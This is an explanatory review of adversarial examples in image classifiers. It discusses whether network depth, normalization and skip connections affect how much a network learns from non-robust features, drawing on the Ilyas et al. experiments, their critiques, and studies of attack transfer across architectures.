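# How network depth and design affect the learning of non-robust features

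## Adversarial examples, non-robust features and the parts of a convolutional network

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by no more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

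Researchers still disagree about why this works. One widely accepted explanation, from 2019, is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. If so, a deeper network, or one with normalization layers or skip connections, might learn more of these patterns than another network trained on the same images. Testing this idea takes some care because researchers describe several different measurements in the same way.

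### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so an ε of 0.5 allows very different attacks under the two norms.

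Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with n, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image. The fast gradient sign method applies the same one-step attack to a deep network, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in place of the weights.

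The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats that step. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
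4. Where a value now lies further than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where Π stands for the projection back into the allowed range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

A targeted attack works the same way but lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class.

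Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Standard training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on unmodified images only. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

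Each step of adversarial training runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed copies. This lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training, with a robust accuracy of 45.8% at a budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 reached 94.1% clean and 0.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 after standard training, and 87.8% and 61.6% after adversarial training. The 61.6% is not comparable with the 45.8% because Crawford and colleagues used a targeted attack, and forcing one particular error is harder than causing any error.

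Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. The same network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many early defences only made the gradients useless to the attacker, and that their reported robustness collapsed under better attacks. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two automated variants of PGD, one attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one that needs no gradients.

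The choice of attack can change the measured ranking of architectures. In the supplement to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a Wide ResNet-50-2 has higher accuracy than a small XCiT transformer under 100-step PGD at 4/255 (48.4% to 46.0%), but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). The test used 1,000 images, so the gaps are only 24 and 7 images, and neither ranking is secure.

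### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions in general use come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and call any function f from images to real numbers a feature, after rescaling it to mean zero and variance one. "How furry is this image?" would qualify, and so would a faint texture that no person could name. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on average:

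$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after the attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the correct label negative.

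*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that, for linear features, the second quantity equals the feature's correlation with the label minus the largest shift that the attacker can cause.

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Worst-case shift | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Both are useful, but only A is robust. Adding them gives an average score of 1.3 in favour of the correct class, against 0.8 for A alone, so standard training rewards using B. If A and B depend on different pixels and the attack budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker can cause both shifts at once, 1.1 in total. This reduces the sum to 0.2, whereas A alone would keep 0.6, so adversarial training pushes the weight on B towards zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) makes the related argument that, in models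 trained to reproduce their input, every feature the attack flips adds to the loss, and training prunes such features.

Goh also looked for features like B in real data by splitting the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10 into their principal directions of variation. No single direction was both useful and non-robust. Fine-grained, high-frequency directions were less robust but also less useful. However, he obtained a useful non-robust feature by adding up many of these directions, each with the sign that matched its slight correlation with the label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) similarly remarks that such features tend to look like noise when isolated in an image.

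One objection to this account, made in 2023 and summarised in *Natural Jammers* (2026), is that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only under supervised training. If this is right, non-robust features should be described as useful only to networks that learn from labels.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides small filters, or kernels, across its input. Each filter produces one feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. These maps are internal activations and have no fixed relation to the "features" of Ilyas and colleagues. Kernel size is the side length of the patch a filter covers, and stride is the distance the filter moves between positions, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the output. Pooling also shrinks the maps by keeping the maximum or mean of each small patch. Depth is the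 number of layers with trainable weights, and width is the number of filters in each layer.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. It has five convolutional layers, some followed by max pooling, and then fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *Multi-Label Classification on Remote-Sensing Images* (2022) contrasts AlexNet's large kernels, 11×11 with a stride of 4, with the 3×3 kernels and stride of 1 in its successor, VGG.

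*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) studied depth using the VGG networks and found gains at 16 to 19 weight layers. Small kernels limit the number of weights this depth requires. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 patch as one large filter, with 27 weights per pair of input and output channels instead of 49. VGG is still a large network. *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis* (2021) describes VGG-16 as having 13 convolutional layers, five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers, with 138 million parameters.

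GoogLeNet introduced the Inception design, which widens the network instead. Each module runs filters of different sizes side by side on the same input and stacks their feature maps.

ResNet came out of a failure of plain depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, than a plain 18-layer one: 28.54% against 27.94%. The training error was higher as well, so overfitting could not be the reason. Their remedy was the skip connection, which adds a block's input x to the block's output F(x):

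$$y = F(x) + x$$

A block that isn't needed can then output zero. Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, which was 27.88%. ResNet versions range from 18 to 152 layers. They shrink their feature maps mostly with stride-2 convolutions, whereas VGG uses pooling, and they end with global average pooling (one mean per feature map) and a single fully connected layer. Batch normalization follows every convolution and rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current training batch. The original AlexNet and VGG predate batch normalization, but some VGG variants use it.

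DenseNet, introduced by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, concatenates feature maps instead of adding them. Each layer in a block receives the maps of all the layers before it, so L layers have L(L+1)/2 connections, compared with L in a plain network. The layers can be very narrow, with as few as 12 filters, because they can reuse earlier maps instead of computing them again. Average pooling shrinks the maps between blocks.

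VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in depth, normalization, pooling, skip connections and number of parameters, so a difference in robustness between them does not by itself show which of these is responsible. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" avoided this problem in its study of accuracy by comparing plain and residual networks that had the same depth, width and parameter count and differed only in the skip connections.

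### What "captures more non-robust features" can mean

If non-robust features are the only useful signal in the training data, an architecture that learns more of them should reach higher accuracy on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues built such data by relabelling adversarial examples with the class the attack targeted. Other researchers use a network's gradients to infer what it has learned. One measure they use is local input gradient similarity (LIGS), the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a nearby point.

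It can also be a claim about vulnerability, that the architecture loses more accuracy under attack at a given budget, or about transfer, that perturbations made for another network also fool this one. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists three kinds of transfer in order of difficulty: between networks with the same architecture trained on different data, between different architectures trained for the same task, and between networks trained for different tasks. Comparisons of architectures concern the second kind.

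Ilyas and colleagues connect these claims by proposing that networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so they share a vulnerability and perturbations transfer between them. But that theory is being tested here, and the measurements may not rise and fall together.

A network can be vulnerable to direct attack even when adversarial examples made for other networks rarely fool it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD perturbations made for a copy with standard training, and 64.2% against those made for a second adversarially trained copy, but only 45.8% against a direct attack. A transfer rate therefore describes a pair of networks, and a low rate does not show that the target network is safe. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a clearer example. On images with a small artificial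 pattern added, a linear and a quadratic model both remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Flipping the sign of the two centre pixels was enough to fool the quadratic model.

Learning non-robust features and being vulnerable to attack are harder to distinguish by eye, but a short calculation can separate them. Suppose network 1 scores images with the robust feature A from the table, and network 2 adds a term u to that score. The term is zero on every natural image, but an attacker can push it as far as −1.5 against the correct label by changing pixels that A does not use.

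- Network 1, score A: 0.8 on clean images, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under attack.
- Network 2, score A + u: 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 on clean images, 0.8 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.9 under attack.

The two networks make the same predictions on every clean image, and u carries no information about any label. Network 2 has learned nothing from the data beyond what network 1 learned, but its robust accuracy will be far lower.

Under the definition, the sum A + u is a useful, non-robust feature, since it correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation. Goh raised this problem in 2019 with a similar mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about their definition but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture flips only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would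 learn nothing that helps on real test images, but their networks did learn something that helps. The experiment can therefore distinguish a mixture from a single useful, non-robust feature, which the formula cannot do, and measuring robust accuracy is no substitute for the experiment.

Real networks seem to contain terms like u. Crawford and colleagues call the resulting adversarial examples "adversarial bugs", and look for them by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds. If a perturbation fools the original but hardly changes the average output of the copies, they conclude that it exploited a quirk of one set of weights rather than a pattern in the data. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 hardly changed the copies' average output, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The objection is therefore strongest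 at small budgets, though for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 the share at 8/255 was still 36.6%.

Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, raises robust accuracy without making the learned features more robust. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter the features that the copies share stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. A choice of architecture can presumably have the same effect. The test assumes that copies of a network learn the same features whatever the seed, which Crawford and colleagues expect to be false for some architectures and datasets. The test would count a real pattern in the data as a bug if only one copy learned it.

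## Five architectures trained on one network's non-robust features

The idea that some architectures learn more non-robust features than others goes back to one plot in the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. The paper's main experiment trains a classifier on images in which the only helpful patterns are non-robust. The plot compares how well five architectures learn from such images.

### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

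For CIFAR-10, the experiment has six steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Assign a target class to each training image.
3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the ResNet-50 for 100 steps, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that it assigns the image to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the perturbed images and their new labels, using standard training.
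6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a bird labelled "cat" still shows a bird, because the attack is too weak to change robust features such as the shape of a wing. But the attack added non-robust features that the ResNet-50 associates with cats. If the new network recognises ordinary cats in step 6, it presumably learned to do so from those features.

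Ilyas and colleagues assigned the target classes in two ways. In the random-label version, each image gets a random class, so its robust features carry almost no information about its new label. In the permuted version, each image gets the next class in the list, so all birds are labelled "cat" and all cats are labelled "deer". Robust features then predict the new label very well during training but give the wrong answer in the test, where a network that has learned to recognise the shape of a cat will label cats as deer.

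| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks trained on the two relabelled sets learned a good deal about ordinary images. They also scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (permuted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result does not depend on the particular test images.

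On the permuted set, the new network can fit its training labels by learning either kind of feature. Ilyas and colleagues measured its reliance on each by also scoring it against test labels shifted one class along. It matched the correct label on 43.7% of images and the shifted label on 16.2%, so it relied more on the non-robust features. They then repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network in step 1. An attack this small rarely changes that network's predictions, so it adds few useful non-robust features to the images. This time the new network matched the correct label on 5.8% of images and the shifted label on 65.5%.

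The random-label result is less secure, because a small perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature's correlation with the label 0. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label in every image, which raises the correlation to 0.1. A network can learn the correct rule for telling cats from dogs from that weak correlation. If the labels are swapped instead, the correlation starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so a network that learns from the feature still learns the wrong rule.

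Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features from a robust linear model. The classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the random-label set, and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the permuted set. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since a deep robust network might reveal more leakage than a linear one. He compares it with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet accuracy. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. The control with the adversarially trained network fits this reading. Its perturbations contain few non-robust features, yet a new network trained on the random-label version still reached 25.2%.

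Engstrom and colleagues accept that robust features leak into the random-label set, and reply that they designed the permuted set partly to rule this out. Goh agrees that the result from the permuted set is better supported. Engstrom and colleagues used the permuted set to compare architectures.

### The plot of five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues theorized that perturbations transfer between networks with similar non-robust features. They therefore predicted that the ResNet-50's perturbations would most often fool the architectures that learn most from them. To test this, they trained five architectures, including a VGG, on the permuted set and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations transferred to networks of each architecture with standard training.

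The architectures that learned more from the set were also more susceptible to transferred attacks. Ilyas and colleagues published this result as a scatter plot with one point per architecture, without a table of values. They found the same pattern with a stricter measure of transfer, which counts an attack only if the second network also predicts the target class. The stricter measure matters because a fragile network might misclassify perturbed images for reasons unrelated to the target class.

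VGG lies far behind the other architectures. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) noted this gap and suggested that VGG does not capture non-robust features as well as the others do. He was looking for a reason why VGG works unusually well in style transfer, where a program repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. He cautioned that the features in this experiment are the ones that ResNet-50 captures, so the plot shows only how well each architecture captures those.

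The caveat can reverse the ranking. Suppose ResNet-50 uses 60 non-robust features. Network P uses 40, and shares 35 of them with ResNet-50. Network Q uses 60 but shares only 20. P will probably learn more from the relabelled images and be fooled more often by ResNet-50's perturbations, even though Q uses more non-robust features. Q would appear where VGG does in the plot.

A fuller experiment would build a permuted set from each of the five architectures and train all five on each set, making 25 combinations, of which the 2019 plot covers five. An architecture that learns more non-robust features in general would do well on every set, while one that just resembles ResNet-50 would do well only on sets from ResNet-50 and similar networks.

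VGG's low accuracy on the permuted set could also mean that it tends to learn robust features when both kinds are available. Such a network would learn to label cat shapes as deer and score badly in the test, even if it could learn the non-robust features well on their own. Scoring each architecture against the shifted labels would help settle this, but Ilyas and colleagues published those scores for only one network trained on the set. Using the random-label set would remove most of the competition between the two kinds of feature but would allow some leakage.

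VGG may also be harder to train because it lacks ResNet's skip connections. The permuted set may make this worse, since its two kinds of cues point to different classes at test time and small differences in training could decide which kind a network ends up using. Ilyas and colleagues list one learning rate and batch size for the permuted CIFAR-10 set, with no separate values for each architecture. If they chose settings that suited ResNet-50 and used them throughout, VGG was at a disadvantage. Fair tuning is difficult anyway because, as they point out, held-out images from the relabelled set have the wrong labels too, so a good validation score does not predict a good score on ordinary images.

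However, difficulty in training explains only one of the plot's two measurements. The transfer rates come from networks trained on ordinary images, so trouble with the permuted set does not explain why the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fool an ordinary VGG less often. A lack of resemblance to ResNet-50 explains both measurements, but so does Nakano's suggestion that VGG learns fewer non-robust features, and the plot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

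A lack of batch normalization probably does not explain VGG's position in the plot. The original VGG lacks it and ResNet-50 has it, but Ilyas and colleagues do not specify which version of VGG they used. The CIFAR-10 VGG in their group's public code library has batch normalization after every convolution, and one fully connected layer at the end instead of three. It is likely, though unconfirmed, that they used a VGG of this kind. If so, something other than missing normalization set it apart from ResNet-50, and depth, skip connections and pooling remain possible explanations.

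Finally, the plot has only five points. Five architectures can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly about once in 120 attempts, or once in 24 without VGG. VGG's point is also far enough from the rest to have a large influence on any line fitted through them. The plot is reasonable evidence that learning from a network's perturbations is correlated with being fooled by them, but it is weak evidence about any one architecture.

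### Perturbations that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the experiment depends on how the attacker finds the perturbations. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f but no other. To do this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. His attack then lowers the sum of two losses, where y is the correct class and t is the target:

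$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

The first term pushes f towards predicting the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class, so the attack has to avoid any pattern that would also make them predict the target.

Nakkiran tested these perturbations on freshly trained ResNet-18s. He then used the perturbations to build a permuted training set, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a new network on it. The table compares the results with those for ordinary PGD. A perturbation counts as transferring only if the second network predicts the target class.

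| Attack | Success on f | Transfer to a new ResNet-18 | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

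His perturbations fooled the classifier f almost every time, but they rarely transferred to other networks, and the network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target classes. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just "bugs" in one classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist. They had claimed that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, which allows for other causes. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of architectures and report that it falls on the trendline, because its perturbations do not transfer and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing.

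Nakkiran's point is good evidence for the link between transfer and learning, but it does not help explain why architectures such as VGG and ResNet-50 differ. The original five points come from training different architectures on the same perturbations, whereas Nakkiran's comes from different perturbations, with a ResNet-18 attacking other ResNet-18s. It lies near zero on both axes because of how he built the attack. His ℓ2 budget was also five times as large as the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

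The attack's second term avoids features of the target class, but it also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident of the correct class. The perturbed images may therefore contain extra non-robust features of their original class, even though they are labeled as the next class. That would help explain why the new network scored only 2.8% on the correct labels, well below the 10% expected from guessing. If so, Nakkiran's images carry no useful features of the target class, but they might still contain other non-robust features.

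The results for ordinary PGD also vary. In defence of the permuted set, Engstrom and colleagues argue that networks trained on it follow the non-robust features more than the robust ones, citing a split of 43.7% for the correct labels to 16.2% for the shifted ones. Nakkiran's ℓ2 attack gave a much closer split of 33.2% to 27.3%, and his ℓ∞ attack reversed it, at 23.7% to 40.4%. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the attack, the budget or the network, so a ranking of architectures based on one attack at one budget might change with a different attack or budget.

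Nakkiran says his other example has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Yet when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, a change of only 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable later in training, as its decision boundary bent around the wrong labels. An architecture that fits noisy labels more readily could therefore be easier to attack without having learned more non-robust features.

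He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all natural images, as A + u matched A in the earlier example. Whether a dataset "has" non-robust features then depends on which functions one considers, and therefore on the family of classifiers. If he is right, it makes little sense to treat the data as containing a fixed set of non-robust features and ask how many of them an architecture learns.

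### A dataset that makes standard training more robust

A second dataset in the 2019 paper bears more directly on whether architecture is to blame for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and keep the robust ones. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and wrote g(x) for the activations in its second-to-last layer, which are the features that its final layer uses to choose a class. For each training image x they took another training image at random and changed it, over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until its activations matched those of x:

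$$\min_{x_r} \; \left\| g(x_r) - g(x) \right\|_2$$

The resulting image x_r keeps the label of x. Because the starting image was random, its own features have no systematic relation to that label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still predict it. A second set, built in the same way from a ResNet-50 with standard training, serves as a control.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
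|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Standard training on the "robustified" images, those matched to the robust network, raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second type of attack lowered that accuracy by at most two points. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the network that produced the images.

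Engstrom and colleagues argue from this that no single component of standard training fully explains adversarial examples. ResNets trained with batch normalization and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way of updating a network's weights) became much more robust when only the training images changed, so these components don't make a classifier vulnerable on every dataset.

The argument shows that a component is not sufficient to cause vulnerability on every dataset, but it could still increase vulnerability on the ordinary images people use to train classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues explicitly deny that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. They suggest, for example, that only certain architectures may be able to learn the useful features that cause vulnerability. This is compatible with the argument, because the data can supply non-robust features while the architecture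 influences which of them a network learns.

The network trained on the robustified dataset was also much less robust than the adversarially trained one, with 21.9% accuracy against 70.9% at an attack budget of 0.5. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77.3% on the robustified training images, 62.5% on new images robustified in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

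Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on their version of the robustified images kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the original figure. Against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, a supervised classifier trained on images from an ℓ∞-adversarially trained network kept only 3.5%, compared with 0.0% after training on ordinary images. This is a harder test, because that budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The robustified images are therefore still a good counterexample to blaming architecture for vulnerability to small ℓ2 perturbations, but a weak one at this ℓ∞ budget, where changing the data helped very little. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data.

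### Do non-robust features help only supervised networks?

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features should be called useful. Ilyas and colleagues tested them only on supervised networks, which will use anything that predicts the label. Even a meaningless mark stamped on every image of one class would pass that test. Li and colleagues propose that a useful feature should also help under other training methods.

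The researchers tried three training methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. For each method, they trained one network on ordinary images, one on images restricted to robust features and one on images restricted to non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. A score of 1 would mean that training on the restricted images led to the same accuracy as training on ordinary ones.

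On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.79 under every method, including supervised training. Non-robust features worked well under supervised training but scored 0.43 under contrastive learning and 0.31 in the worst case. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one training method. They also found that non-robust features extracted from networks trained without labels did not carry over to other methods.

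The result may be partly due to the methods themselves. All three hide, distort or add noise to their training images, which could wipe out faint patterns before a network can learn them. The features would then still be real regularities in the data, but these methods would discard them. Either way, the objection doesn't affect comparisons between supervised networks, because every architecture in the 2019 plot learned from labels. But a difference between two architectures might disappear or reverse under another training method.

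Li and colleagues compared the effects of architecture and training method by measuring how well adversarial examples transfer between networks. The examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained by contrastive learning. Li and colleagues infer that the training method affects transfer much more than the architecture does. But they did not test a VGG, the one architecture whose results had differed from the others' in 2019.

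## Whether different architectures share the same weaknesses

VGG's position in the five-architecture plot is hard to interpret without knowing whether architectures tend to learn the same non-robust features. Researchers have studied this by counting how often attacks transfer between many architectures and by comparing the networks' internal activations.

### Attack transfer between 69 architectures

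Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers and tested each one's adversarial examples on the others. They gave every pair a score, which they call similarity by attack transferability (SAT). For networks A and B, let X_AB be the set of images that both classify correctly. For an image x with label y, let x_A be a copy perturbed to fool A, and x_B a copy perturbed to fool B. The score is

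$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{I}[A(x_B) \ne y] + \mathbb{I}[B(x_A) \ne y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

Here 𝕀 is 1 if the network gets the perturbed image wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and ε_s is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If A's adversarial examples fool B on 20% of the images and B's fool A on 10%, the average is 15% and the score is log 15, or about 2.7. The maximum is log 100, about 4.6, when every attack transfers.

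Hwang and colleagues took networks from a public library of pretrained models. They kept only those with 79% to 83% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison, and excluded networks trained on extra data or trained to copy another network. They attacked the networks on 5,000 images using 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. On a sample of eight networks, scores based on AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98 with those based on PGD, so the choice of attack matters little for this measure.

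The comparison used many versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them through self-attention.

| Networks compared | Average score | Typical transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s, different starting weights | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s, different learning rates and similar settings | 4.05 | 57% |
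| ResNet-50s, different training regimes | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different starting weights | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S, different learning rates and similar settings | 4.22 | 68% |
| ViT-S, different training regimes | 3.44 | 31% |
| The 69 architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

The last column converts each average score back into a percentage. Because it averages logarithms, it somewhat understates the ordinary mean.

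Attacks usually transfer between separately trained copies of one architecture but not between different architectures. Most of a network's weaknesses at a perturbation budget of 8/255 therefore recur when the same architecture is trained again. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that few attacks on a standard ResNet-50 at that budget depend on one particular set of weights.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects similarity more than training does, the opposite of what Li and colleagues inferred. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the 69 networks also differ in their starting weights, their settings and, to some extent, their training regimes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But the regimes they tried on a single architecture were unusually varied, and included training without labels. Li and colleagues used three convolutional networks,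 while the 69 include transformers and other designs that differ much more from one another. Both could be right if training matters more than architecture among convolutional networks but less across families.

### Which design choices group networks together

To find out which design choices matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict a pair's score from the components on which the two networks differ. They then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The basic family (convolutional, transformer and so on) mattered most. The stem (the first layer or layers, which process the raw pixels) and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation function and attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and uses less computation, made little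 difference.

The effect of resolution may be partly an artefact of resizing. When two networks take images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resize the perturbed image before testing it on the second network. This can blur a fine perturbation, which would lower the transfer rate even if the two networks had identical weaknesses.

They also sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are in the same group, so doubling the depth did not change a ResNet's weaknesses enough to separate them. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which uses statistics from each image instead of the whole batch, is in that group too. A ResNet-50 without any normalization is in a different group, but normalization may not be the reason, because that network and the others in its group take larger images than the ordinary ResNet-50.

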